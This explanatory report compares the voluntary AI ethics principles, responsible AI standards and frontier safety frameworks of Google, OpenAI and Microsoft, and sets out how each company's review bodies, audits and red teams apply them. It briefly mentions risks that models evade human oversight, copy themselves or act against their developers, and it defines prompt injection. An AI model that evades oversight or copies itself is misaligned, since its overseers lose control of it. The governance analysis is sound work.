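# AI ethics and safety frameworks at Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, and how their review boards, audits and red teams work

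## What a voluntary AI framework is and what has to be checked

A voluntary AI framework is a set of rules that a company writes for itself and publishes about how it will build, test and release AI. Google, OpenAI and Microsoft each have several, which can range from a page of values to a long policy on catastrophic risk, and the company can usually change them when it likes. To carry out the rules, they rely on review bodies, audits of their systems and red-teaming. Review bodies are boards, councils or forums that advise on or decide whether an AI system may go ahead. In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm, to find its faults before others do.

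Anyone who carries out the work a voluntary AI framework calls for, or judges whether a company did it, has to compare the company's public promises with its conduct. Most of that conduct takes place inside the company, often on models that outsiders cannot yet use, so it helps to know exactly what each promise covers and when it applies.

### Models, systems and releases

Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model from a system in the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A model is a program that takes an input, such as a question, and produces an output. A system combines one or more models with the parts that make them usable, such as a chat window and a content filter. Testers who examine only the model cannot learn how well the product team's filter will work, and a clean result for one chatbot does not apply to another company's app that runs the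 same model without the filter.

An evaluation is a test of a model or system under set conditions, such as a scored set of several hundred chemistry questions. A safeguard is a measure that lowers the chance or severity of harm, such as a filter, restricted access or monitoring. Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Release means making a trained model available for others to use, study, modify or build into their own systems. Deployment means putting a system to work in a real setting, which can happen before release because staff may use a model inside the company well before the public does. A company that promises tests "before release" has therefore not committed to testing before internal use.

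### Three layers of rules

The most visible layer is a company's ethics principles, a short public list of values such as fairness or accountability. Google adopted its AI Principles in 2018. Such values are too general for engineers to build from, so a company also needs a responsible AI standard, an internal rulebook that turns principles into requirements for product teams. Microsoft calls its rulebook the Responsible AI Standard and reports in 2026 that it has redesigned it. The new version separates the duties of people who develop AI from those of people who deploy it, and sets different requirements for models, platform services and applications.

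Google divides the same work between content policies and launch requirements. For example, according to Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025), applications that generate audiovisual content must include a robust way of marking where the content came from, such as Google's watermark SynthID. Unlike a principle, this is a requirement that a reviewer can check with a yes or no.

The newest layer is the frontier safety framework, a published policy on severe risks from the most capable models. It relies on capability thresholds, which are stated levels of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards or halt. OpenAI's version is called the Preparedness Framework, and Google's is called the Frontier Safety Framework. In its filing under the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Google describes this policy as a complement to its existing safety practices.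 A company would need both because a hiring tool that ranks women below equally qualified men may never come near a capability threshold, while a model that could help somebody build a biological weapon might meet every fairness requirement.

### Three kinds of check

The team that built a system checks it first. That team knows the system best and usually has the most to lose from a delay. People elsewhere in the company can then review the system with less at stake in the launch, though they still work for the same company. Third-party assessors are independent of both the developer and its customers, but they see only what the company lets them see.

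The *AI RMF Core* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes similar distinctions. It recommends that regular assessments involve internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system "and/or" independent assessors. The "and/or" means that a company can follow the recommendation without involving anyone from outside.

Google's Gemini 3 model is an example of how the layers and checks apply to one product. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a process that starts well before there is a product to launch, with research into the risks that new abilities might bring. The AI Principles and the content policies then set the aims. Developers train the model to follow the policies through fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and reinforcement learning (training by reward), and engineers put safety filters around it.

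The next step is testing. Google developed Gemini 3 with its internal safety and security teams and put it through what it calls the most comprehensive safety evaluations of any Google model up to that time. Google also has a specialist group, the Content Adversarial Red Team, which completed more than 350 exercises in 2025. That figure covers the group's whole year, so readers can't tell from it how much of the work was on Gemini 3. Under the Frontier Safety Framework, Google compared the model with its "Critical Capability Levels", which are capability thresholds for dangers such as cyberattacks and harmful manipulation of users. It published a separate report on why it judged the model safe to deploy.

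The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also had early access, and Google obtained assessments from independent evaluators including Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode. The Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, decides whether to approve model releases, while applications built on a model go through other reviews. After launch, automated systems and human reviewers look for misuse.

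Google writes that outside scrutiny "validates" that its models adhere to the practices in its Frontier Safety Framework. But in the Gemini 3 case study, it names the testers without giving their findings or saying how much time and what access they had, and the names alone can't support its claim.

Before releasing Copilot Health, a service for health questions, Microsoft consulted more than 250 licensed clinicians from over two dozen countries about the product's clarity, helpfulness and safety. Their advice is useful, but NIST treats consulting experts as support for an assessment, and a clinician who comments on a product has not necessarily examined the company's evidence. Microsoft also mentions a new external testing framework, which could mean that outsiders ran the tests or only that they wrote the method.

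### The four NIST functions

Google and Microsoft both describe their work in terms from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (*AI RMF 1.0*), a voluntary guide published in 2023. It has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. According to the framework, govern applies to the whole organisation, while the other three can apply to a particular system at a particular stage.

Suppose a company wants to build a tool that ranks job applicants. It governs by writing policies, training staff, keeping an inventory of its AI systems and making executives responsible for decisions about risk. The team maps the risks by recording what the tool is for, who will use it, which laws apply and whom it could harm. The company should then know enough to make an initial decision on whether to build the tool. Testers measure the most significant risks first, perhaps by comparing how often the tool favours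 men and women, and write down any risks they will not or cannot measure. The company manages the risks by deciding whether to go ahead, dealing with the risks in order of priority, documenting the risk that remains and making sure that somebody can switch the tool off.

NIST warns that these actions are not a checklist and need not follow a fixed order. Each company sets its own risk tolerance, the amount of risk it will accept, and NIST asks for evidence that residual risk stays within it. Two companies could therefore both follow the guide faithfully, yet one could release a much more dangerous product than the other. NIST is now revising the 2023 version.

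The table compares some of Google's 2025 entries with Microsoft's from 2026. A model card is a document published with a model that reports its uses, limits and safety tests. Agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material the AI reads.

| Function | Google, 2025 | Microsoft, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Launch requirements, leadership reviews, model cards | Re-engineered Responsible AI Standard, new tooling |
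| Map | Risk research, advice from outside experts, a taxonomy of risks | Enhanced risk taxonomies, threat modelling for agents |
| Measure | Red-teaming, evaluations before and after launch | Broader internal evaluations, external testing framework for Copilot Health |
| Manage | Safety filters, phased launches, monitoring of user feedback | Defences against prompt injection, wider use of safety classifiers |

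NIST, Google and Microsoft each place the release decision differently. NIST puts the decision to proceed under "manage". Google put its leadership reviews, which end in a launch decision, under "govern". Microsoft describes a central pre-release oversight process that complements the four functions. A reader who checks only a company's "manage" chapter may therefore miss the decision. Google's 2026 report makes the search harder because it replaces the four function names with seven headings of its own, including "Mitigation" and "Governance Forums".

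### From company principles to law

Google's 2018 principles date from a period when companies mostly made promises on their own. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, says his company's principled approach began in 2016. Governments began to collect promises from several companies at once in July 2023, when seven of them, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

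The seven companies promised internal and external security testing before release, partly by independent experts. They also promised to share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), help outsiders report vulnerabilities and develop ways of marking AI-generated content. Finally, they promised to publish their systems' capabilities and limits, study risks to society such as discrimination, and build AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

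The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), a fuller text from September, lists what red teams should examine. These include whether a model can help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons or cyberattacks, whether it can control physical systems or copy itself, and whether it is biased.

Where the July text mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful overall than the industry's best at the time, according to the excerpt in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks*. It therefore excludes OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, which were already in use. The September version instead compares each new model with the same company's most advanced model. A cheaper model that does not surpass its maker's best therefore falls outside the red-teaming and reporting promises, however many people use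 it. The July promises also did not detail who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable, as an Associated Press report carried in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) pointed out.

Companies began to publish frontier safety frameworks in September 2023. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies, again including Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, promised in May 2024 to have one by the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each company would set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, explain how it would keep risks below them, and assign roles and resources for doing so. If no safeguard could keep the risk below a threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

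That last promise goes well beyond anything in the White House texts, although the company keeps control of most of the terms. It sets the thresholds, with input from "trusted actors", and assesses whether residual risk stays below them. It may withhold information from the public when disclosure would increase risk or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. It may change its approach if it publishes its reasons. It has to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing its models and its adherence to the framework, so it could comply by stating that no outsiders are involved.

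The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the companies' promises in the UK government's announcement *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), but said regulation would have to accompany them. Twelve companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, have published safety policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

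Some of what these frameworks cover is now required by law. European Union duties for makers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and a California law on frontier developers took effect in January 2026. The companies that signed the White House commitments had said they intended them to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

### Four questions for a judge

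A check has to establish what the company promised, including whether the promise covers a model or a system, whether it applies before internal use, before release or afterwards, and which version of the document was in force at that time. Companies revise their frameworks, so someone who checks last year's release against today's text may apply the wrong rule. The wording also matters, because a company can break a promise that it "will not deploy" but can hardly break a statement that it "aims to deploy responsibly".

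A review body may be able to stop a release or only comment on it. At Google, the Launch Review forum approves model releases, whereas the AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and members of the parent company's board, advises on the long-term effects of very capable AI. Both are listed under "Governance Forums", but only the Launch Review forum has a stated power over a particular release.

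The version tested should be the version released, with the same safeguards switched on, and the developers should name the risks they did not measure. *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, from the civil-society project CADE, relays the finding that evaluations before deployment do not always predict behaviour in the real world. Anyone judging a framework therefore also needs the monitoring records from after launch.

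To check a claim in a voluntary framework, a reader needs to know which person or organisation outside the company can confirm it, what they were allowed to see, and whether they may publish a result that the company dislikes. Anyone with the product and a detector can check for a watermark. But if the company says a review body considered a risk and accepted it, the evidence may be minutes that only employees have read.

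## Reading ethics principles and standards for what they require

Companies mix duties with hopes in their ethics principles and standards, often in the same paragraph. A reader can separate them by noting, for each clause, who must act, when, what they must do, what record they must leave and what exempts the company. Missing answers are also informative. For example, if a clause requires no record, an assessor a year later has no required record to request.

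The table splits three clauses in this way. One comes from Google's AI Principles of June 2018, which listed weapons among the applications the company would not pursue. Another, goal A1 of Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard (2022), covers impact assessments, which are written accounts of how a system may affect people, organisations and society. The third, from OpenAI's 2018 Charter, concerns a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

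| Part of the clause | Google, weapons | Microsoft, goal A1 | OpenAI, Charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | "We", with no named office | The team building the system, and its reviewers | "We", with no named office |
| Trigger | A plan to design or deploy AI whose principal purpose or implementation is to injure people | Any new AI system; then every year, each new intended use and each release stage | A "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first |
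| Duty | Do not do it | Complete the assessment early and get it approved before development starts | Stop competing with the project and start assisting it |
| Record | None stated | The completed form and its updates | None stated |
| Way out | Work with some other principal purpose | No exemption stated, but each part of the company identifies its own reviewers | OpenAI works out the specifics case by case |

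Microsoft's clause is the least dramatic of these and by far the easiest to check, because an assessor can ask for the completed form and compare its date with the date development started. Google's clause ruled out a whole line of business, but an outsider could catch a breach only by learning of a contract that both parties would probably keep quiet. OpenAI's clause would require the biggest sacrifice from the company. The typical trigger OpenAI gave, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", depends on its own estimate, and OpenAI would also judge whether the rival shared its values.

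Other clauses in Google's 2018 principles are weaker. The company "will seek to avoid" unjust impacts on people, and will test AI in constrained environments "in appropriate cases", but Google decides which cases are appropriate.

### Google's principles and their revision

Google wrote its 2018 principles under pressure from its staff. It had developed AI for Project Maven, a US military project to analyse drone footage. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, reported that thousands of employees signed a petition in April calling on the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the partnership, and that dozens resigned the following month. Google confirmed only days before it published the principles that it would not renew the contract, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*. Pichai did not specify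 how the company would be accountable for following the principles.

Besides weapons, Google ruled out technologies likely to cause overall harm, surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", and technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. The exclusion for overall harm was a weighing test, because Google could still proceed despite a material risk of harm if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Google did not say which surveillance norms it meant. In the weapons clause, "principal purpose" does not cover a general-purpose model that an army uses for targeting, although "or implementation" might. Google also said that it would continue to work with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

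On 4 February 2025, Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance, AFP reported in Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). Google's revised *AI Principles* have three headings (bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress) and no list of excluded applications.

Google kept its weighing test almost word for word, and still undertakes to develop and deploy AI where the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. It removed the clauses that had applied regardless of the benefits. In 2018, international law and human rights were grounds for refusing a project. Google now promises "appropriate" human oversight, due diligence and ways of gathering feedback to keep its work in line with users' goals, its responsibilities to society and the same legal and human rights principles.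 Google must have these mechanisms, but it decides what is appropriate, and the clause has no rule for cases where a user's goals conflict with human rights.

Google gave its reasons the same day in a blog post, *Responsible AI*. It said AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology, and that the G7, the International Organization for Standardization and individual democracies had published frameworks that could serve as a common baseline. Google also cited a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that protects people, promotes growth and "supports national security". Google said it would still assess each piece of work and consider whether a customer needed custom development or only widely available technology. Its product policies and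 terms of use would still prohibit illegal use, among other things.

Critics objected to both the wording and the military work. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) calls the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless", and EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles, Breaking Promise to Limit Military Use* (2025) criticizes vague language that would permit weapons and surveillance. Human Rights Watch called the change "stark", as quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *Google ditches promise not to develop AI weapons*. Computer Weekly asked Google whether it would place any limits on national security applications and got no response.

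The critics are right about the wording. Google's argument about competition gives a reason to work with the armed forces of democracies. But it doesn't explain why Google also needed to drop its exclusion of surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, because that exclusion would never have affected a democracy that kept to those norms.

The change also affects Google's internal reviews. Google wrote in February 2026 that expert reviews of its AI launches are "guided by our AI Principles". Before the revision, a reviewer who opposed a weapons project could cite a line that forbade it, but a reviewer relying on the principles today has to win an argument about the project's benefits and risks.

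### Microsoft's standard

Microsoft's six principles are fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. They are as general as Google's. The fairness principle in *Principles and approach*, for example, is that AI systems should treat all people fairly. Microsoft stands out because it published a full version of the next layer down. According to a company blog post (Microsoft, 2022), a principle such as accountability breaks down into goals, such as impact assessment and human oversight, and each goal consists of requirements, which are steps that teams must take. Microsoft then matches tools and practices to particular requirements.

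The 2022 Standard has 17 numbered goals, each with a line on when it applies, which is worth reading first. Goal A1 applies to all AI systems, but Goal F1, on giving demographic groups a similar quality of service, applies only where Microsoft could remedy the differences "by building the system differently". A team that believes it could not remedy them that way has a reason to skip the whole goal.

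Readers also need to separate requirements from recommendations. Goal F3, which covers outputs that stereotype, demean or erase groups of people, recommends red-teaming but does not require it. It also does not require teams to set release criteria, the targets that several other goals make them define before testing. Microsoft acknowledges that methods for reducing these harms are less advanced than those for other kinds of unfairness. Without required release criteria, a team can meet every requirement of F3 and still release a system that stereotypes people, provided it has tested the system, reconsidered the design, documented the results and told customers about the risks.

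Even where Microsoft's Standard calls for release criteria, a team can comply without meeting them. Under goal A5, on human oversight, a team sets its own criteria and tests a near-release version of the system against them. If the system falls short, the team consults its reviewers and writes a plan for managing the gap "until it can be closed". For a sensitive use (one that could affect life opportunities, cause injury or restrict human rights), the team must also consult Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI. The requirement does not oblige the team to delay the release, so an assessor who finds a missed target and a written plan would have to conclude that the team complied, whatever they think of the system.

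Goal A3 is somewhat stricter. If evidence shows that a system isn't fit for an intended use, Microsoft must revise the documentation and publish it to customers. Microsoft may discontinue the system, but it can instead act to close the gap.

The public text is also incomplete. The goals on privacy, security and accessibility only refer to other company policies. Teams must check whether a system is a "Restricted Use", but the Standard does not list the restricted uses. Microsoft also removed internal links, references and examples before publication. It did release the blank form that goal A1 requires, the Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template from Microsoft (2022), so outsiders can see what a proper record should look like, although the completed assessments are internal.

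Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes the Standard that replaced this one. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped develop it. A Developer Chapter covers the AI that Microsoft builds. A Deployer Chapter, the Standard's first, covers other companies' AI applications that Microsoft gives to its staff or offers to the public through its own websites and products. Core requirements always apply and begin with a duty to "know" the technology, meaning to find out which capabilities or uses need more checks. Scenario requirements also apply in particular cases, such as agents or the frontier models that capability thresholds are meant for.

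The new Sensitive Interactions Policy, one set of scenario requirements, applies to AI that holds open-ended conversations, remembers users and adapts to them from one session to the next. Teams must use techniques to prevent the system from behaving as if it were human, set boundaries that help users avoid emotional entanglement, and add safeguards for young people.

Microsoft apparently has not made the new Standard public. It describes the Standard in the report, in a web summary also called the *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, and in an announcement, *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), but none of these includes the text. The only full public version appears to be the one from 2022, and an assessor can no longer assume that it applies to a product released today.

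The descriptions fill in parts of the split. They give a trigger and a duty for the Sensitive Interactions Policy, but no named person, record or exception. The Deployer Chapter looks firmer, since deployments in restricted categories "cannot proceed" and teams must document the residual risk and their reasons for going ahead. For generative AI, the trigger depends partly on the product team. Employees answer a few factual questions, and an automated process directs them to the requirements that apply. A wrong answer could cause the process to leave out a duty that should apply, and Microsoft has added quality controls to it.

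### OpenAI's commitments

OpenAI spreads its commitments over several texts that bind different parties. The Charter covers the company's own conduct. The Model Spec, first published in 2024, sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave. When instructions conflict, the models should put OpenAI's rules before those of a developer who builds on the model, and the developer's before the user's. The usage policies tell customers what they may not do with OpenAI's products.

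The Model Spec is the easiest document for outsiders to check, because anyone with access to a model can prompt it and compare the answer with the text. But OpenAI presents the Spec as a target and acknowledges that its models do not fully match it yet. An answer that conflicts with the Spec is therefore evidence of a fault in the model, but only weak evidence that OpenAI broke a promise.

A breach of OpenAI's usage policies is harder to see because it happens in a customer's work. The policies also change. Until January 2024 they prohibited "military and warfare" uses. OpenAI then removed those words but kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons or harm people. Computer Weekly lists OpenAI among several developers that loosened their policies during 2024 so that US defence and intelligence agencies could use their systems. An assessor checking an older case should look for archived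 copies of the policies.

OpenAI has also changed its stated mission. In its US tax filing for 2023, the mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the filing for 2024, it was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, without "safely" or the words about financial return. The newer wording is close to that of the 2018 Charter, so the filing alone can't establish that OpenAI gave up a concern for safety. Neither version would help an assessor much, because neither has a trigger, a specific duty or a record.

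### Whether a rule holds when it costs something

Microsoft's dealings with the Israeli military are a rare public test. In May 2025, Microsoft announced that a review had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. In August, the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that the military's Unit 8200 was storing recordings of vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft then opened another review, with the law firm Covington & Burling.

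On 25 September 2025 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense. The review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including details of the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Smith relied on Microsoft's rule against providing technology for the mass surveillance of civilians, which is also in its standard terms of service. Unlike any of Microsoft's six AI principles, that rule has a recognisable trigger and a remedy.

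Microsoft restricted a government customer to uphold the rule, so the rule evidently had some force. The case reflects much less well on the company's own checks. Microsoft worked from its own business records and had not looked at the content the unit stored, because of its privacy commitments to customers. The journalists had sources that Microsoft lacked, and without their reporting the company would probably not have enforced the rule.

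On classified military networks, outsiders are even less likely to supply the missing evidence. Semafor's *Google staff protest AI-Pentagon deal* (2026) reports that more than 600 Google employees wrote to Pichai in April 2026, asking him to keep the company's AI out of classified Pentagon work. Google had reportedly proposed conditions against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. News India Times' *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon* quotes the employees' reply that such uses could still occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". OpenAI had signed a classified deal in February, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, was confident that the contract ruled out mass surveillance in the US and lethal autonomous weapons. The same objection applies to that contract unless OpenAI can see how the military uses its models.

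On 1 May the US Department of War named Google among eight companies with agreements on AI for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner, a former researcher who had opposed the deal, recounts that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, insisted that the AI principles "haven't changed". That may well be true if Hassabis meant the February 2025 text, but it is little comfort, because Google had already removed the clauses that might have blocked the deal.

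### Are principles worth having?

The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt made the best-known case against relying on ethics principles in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). By then, companies and governments had converged on AI principles much like those of medical ethics, such as avoiding harm and respecting autonomy. Mittelstadt argued that these principles work in medicine because the profession has supports that AI development lacked at the time. Doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health and owe the patient a duty of care, whereas AI developers work for companies with other interests. Doctors can also draw on a long professional history of working out what good conduct means in practice, and on established methods, such as ethics committees, for applying principles to cases. They can lose their licences if they behave badly.

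Companies and legislators have since supplied part of what was missing. Microsoft's 2022 Standard is a method for turning principles into practice, though there is little public evidence on how well it works, and the European Union and California now impose some legal duties on developers. Mittelstadt didn't want to abandon principles either, and suggested licensing the developers of high-risk AI. But his point about the duty of care still stands. Goal F2 of Microsoft's Standard, which covers systems that affect access to jobs, loans and housing, requires the company to tell its customers about remaining differences in how often groups get a favourable result. For a hiring tool, the customer is the employer, so a rejected applicant may never hear about those differences.

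Mittelstadt's argument applies even if the companies are sincere. Critics who speak of "ethics washing" suspect them of publishing principles to look responsible and avoid legislation. Another philosopher, Thomas Metzinger, made this charge in 2019 against European Union guidelines he had helped write, after the expert group dropped its list of non-negotiable "red lines". Amnesty International criticized Google's revision similarly, calling self-regulation by technology companies a "facade" and asking for binding law.

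The legal scholar Elettra Bietti replied in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020) that companies' misuse of ethical language is no reason to dismiss moral reasoning itself, which people also need when they criticise companies. Published principles also have a practical use, because they let outsiders see when a company backs away from a commitment. If Google had never listed its exclusions, it could have changed its position on weapons without telling anyone. Because it had listed them, it had to delete the exclusions in public and give reasons, though it went ahead despite the criticism.

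Reading a company's principles cannot settle an accusation about its motives. More useful evidence is a contract the company refused, a launch it delayed or a customer it cut off because of a rule it had already published. Microsoft's September 2025 decision is an example, although a press investigation prompted it. Google announced its withdrawal from Project Maven before it had published any principles, so that withdrawal does not qualify.

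## Reading a frontier safety framework

In a frontier safety framework, reaching a capability threshold triggers a duty, whereas a company's ethics principles seldom specify a trigger. All three companies have revised their frameworks since first publishing them.

OpenAI has two frameworks. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, covers the most serious risks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets new legal duties in California and the European Union. The two overlap, and OpenAI (2026) calls the older one the foundation of its approach. Google's current framework is version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April. Microsoft published its current *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) in February, a year after the first version. Microsoft and OpenAI use the same title,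 so "the Frontier Governance Framework" could mean either document.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, is no longer in force, but people still cite it. Axios' *OpenAI touts 'scientific approach' to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) described a 27-page plan to use a matrix to record a model's risk level in each of several categories. According to AGORA's summary, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the levels ran from low to critical, and OpenAI limited a model's release or further development according to its level. In 2025 OpenAI dropped "low" and "medium" because they had played no part in its work. It began rewriting the framework again in August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, but in September it was still applying the 2025 thresholds to a new model.

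### From a risk to a release decision

The three companies follow much the same steps but use different terms for them. They first choose which risks to track. OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. Severe means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Net new means that nobody could have caused the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021. Biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement meet all five criteria.

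Persuasion was in OpenAI's 2023 framework but did not meet the criteria. OpenAI now handles it through the Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Google and Microsoft both track harmful manipulation, although Google calls its threshold exploratory. OpenAI's 2026 framework also lists manipulation, but without tiers, because OpenAI thinks monitoring after release works better for this risk than testing before it. A model that is unusually good at swaying voters could therefore cross a threshold at Google or Microsoft but not at OpenAI, which has no threshold for manipulation.

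The company then writes threat scenarios, which set out who might cause the harm, by what steps, and where a model would help. For example, a small criminal group might want to shut down a hospital's network but be unable to find a security flaw that would let it in. Microsoft calls this kind of obstacle a technical bottleneck. If tests show that a model can't get the group past it, Microsoft can rule the scenario out early. If the model can, testers use the scenario to decide what to examine next.

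Developers derive capability thresholds from these scenarios. Google DeepMind defines its Critical Capability Levels as the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm by one of the foreseeable routes. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level opens a route with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during development.

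In April 2026 Google added Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. Google has one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and one for models that might evade human oversight, but none for cyberattacks. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a staff member at the research organisation GovAI, supports the earlier trigger but objects that Google never explains how it distinguishes significant harm from severe harm.

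A threshold that refers to "uplift", meaning extra help, also needs a baseline, and the companies use different ones. For biological weapons, OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with a novice who has the tools of 2021. Google compares against a world without generative AI. Microsoft considers what a model adds to the tools available now, including models whose weights anyone can download, so its baseline rises as other developers release better models. A model that Microsoft would have rated "high" two years ago might get a lower rating today even though it is no less dangerous.

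OpenAI then tests the model with automated evaluations that have threshold scores set in advance, and can follow them with "deep dives" such as laboratory studies or red-teaming by experts. Testers try to bring out the model's full capabilities by using a version that almost never refuses and the best available tools, since a determined attacker would do the same. The automated tests let OpenAI release models more often. The Decoder noted that the 2025 framework followed reports of much shorter safety reviews, and that OpenAI's head of preparedness, Johannes Heidecke, thought automation had helped the company strike "a good balance".

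Google sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each Critical Capability Level so that a model can't pass the level unnoticed between two rounds of tests. When a model reaches the threshold, Google draws up a response plan. Google can respond by moving the threshold if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. This may be sensible if the original threshold was too cautious. But a company could also move a threshold because it is under pressure to release a model, so an assessor should ask for the history of each one.

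When a model crosses a threshold, OpenAI lists the ways the harm could happen and picks safeguards for each. It also chooses how to measure whether each safeguard works and sets a score it has to reach. OpenAI records all this in a Safeguards Report, with an estimate of the remaining risk. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then recommends for or against release, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

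### Cyber offence in the three frameworks

The differences are easiest to see when the frameworks are compared on a single risk. In the table, a zero-day is a flaw the software's makers do not yet know about, and an exploit is a working attack that uses a flaw.

| | OpenAI (Preparedness Framework) | Google DeepMind | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the finding and exploiting of useful flaws. Critical: builds zero-day exploits for many well-defended critical systems with no human help, or plans and runs new kinds of attack from a broad goal | One level: enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Significant help to someone planning highly disruptive or destructive attacks, rated low, medium, high or critical |
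| Test | Automated evaluations with preset scores, then expert deep dives if needed | "Early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold | General benchmarks first, then a deeper assessment of models with frontier capabilities |
| Required safeguard | High: safeguards against misuse before release, and against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use. Critical: halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate standards | Measures that bring residual risk to an "acceptable" level before external release, with a safety case; recommended security for model weights | Measures that bring the rating down to low or medium; a pause if Microsoft cannot mitigate the risk enough |
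| Who judges | Safety Advisory Group recommends, leadership decides | "The appropriate governance function" | Microsoft's assessors; internal experts outside the development team decide whether to involve outsiders |

OpenAI's Critical level is the most concrete of these. Two experts could still disagree about how many systems count as "many", but they would be looking for the same kind of evidence. Google's level depends almost entirely on the word "severe", which its framework does not define. The framework also does not name the body that makes the judgment, although Google's other reports name the Launch Review forum.

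Google's framework is weakest on what happens before release. For misuse risks such as cyberattacks, it requires deployment safeguards only for external release, and Google considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with misuse by its own staff. If Google trained a model that met OpenAI's definition of Critical, its cyber rules would not require it to pause training, as long as it judged the weights secure enough. Google's separate rules for models that might act against their developers' wishes cover high-risk internal uses, but not further development.

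Microsoft's gap is in its first screen, which measures general skills such as scientific reasoning and software engineering but doesn't directly test hacking. Microsoft argues that general benchmarks are currently the most useful early sign, and it plans to move towards direct tests. It also screens models it has fine-tuned, but only if the extra training used more than a third of the computing power spent on the original model. A modest amount of training aimed at hacking could fall below that threshold. However, if a model has already had a deeper assessment, Microsoft promises to reassess it after significant fine-tuning.

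Better drafting alone would not easily fix these problems. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body, acknowledges that its member companies find cyber thresholds hard to set and evaluate.

### "Acceptable" risk without a number

All three companies promise to keep residual risk at an acceptable level or to "sufficiently minimize" it, but none gives a probability above which the risk would be unacceptable.

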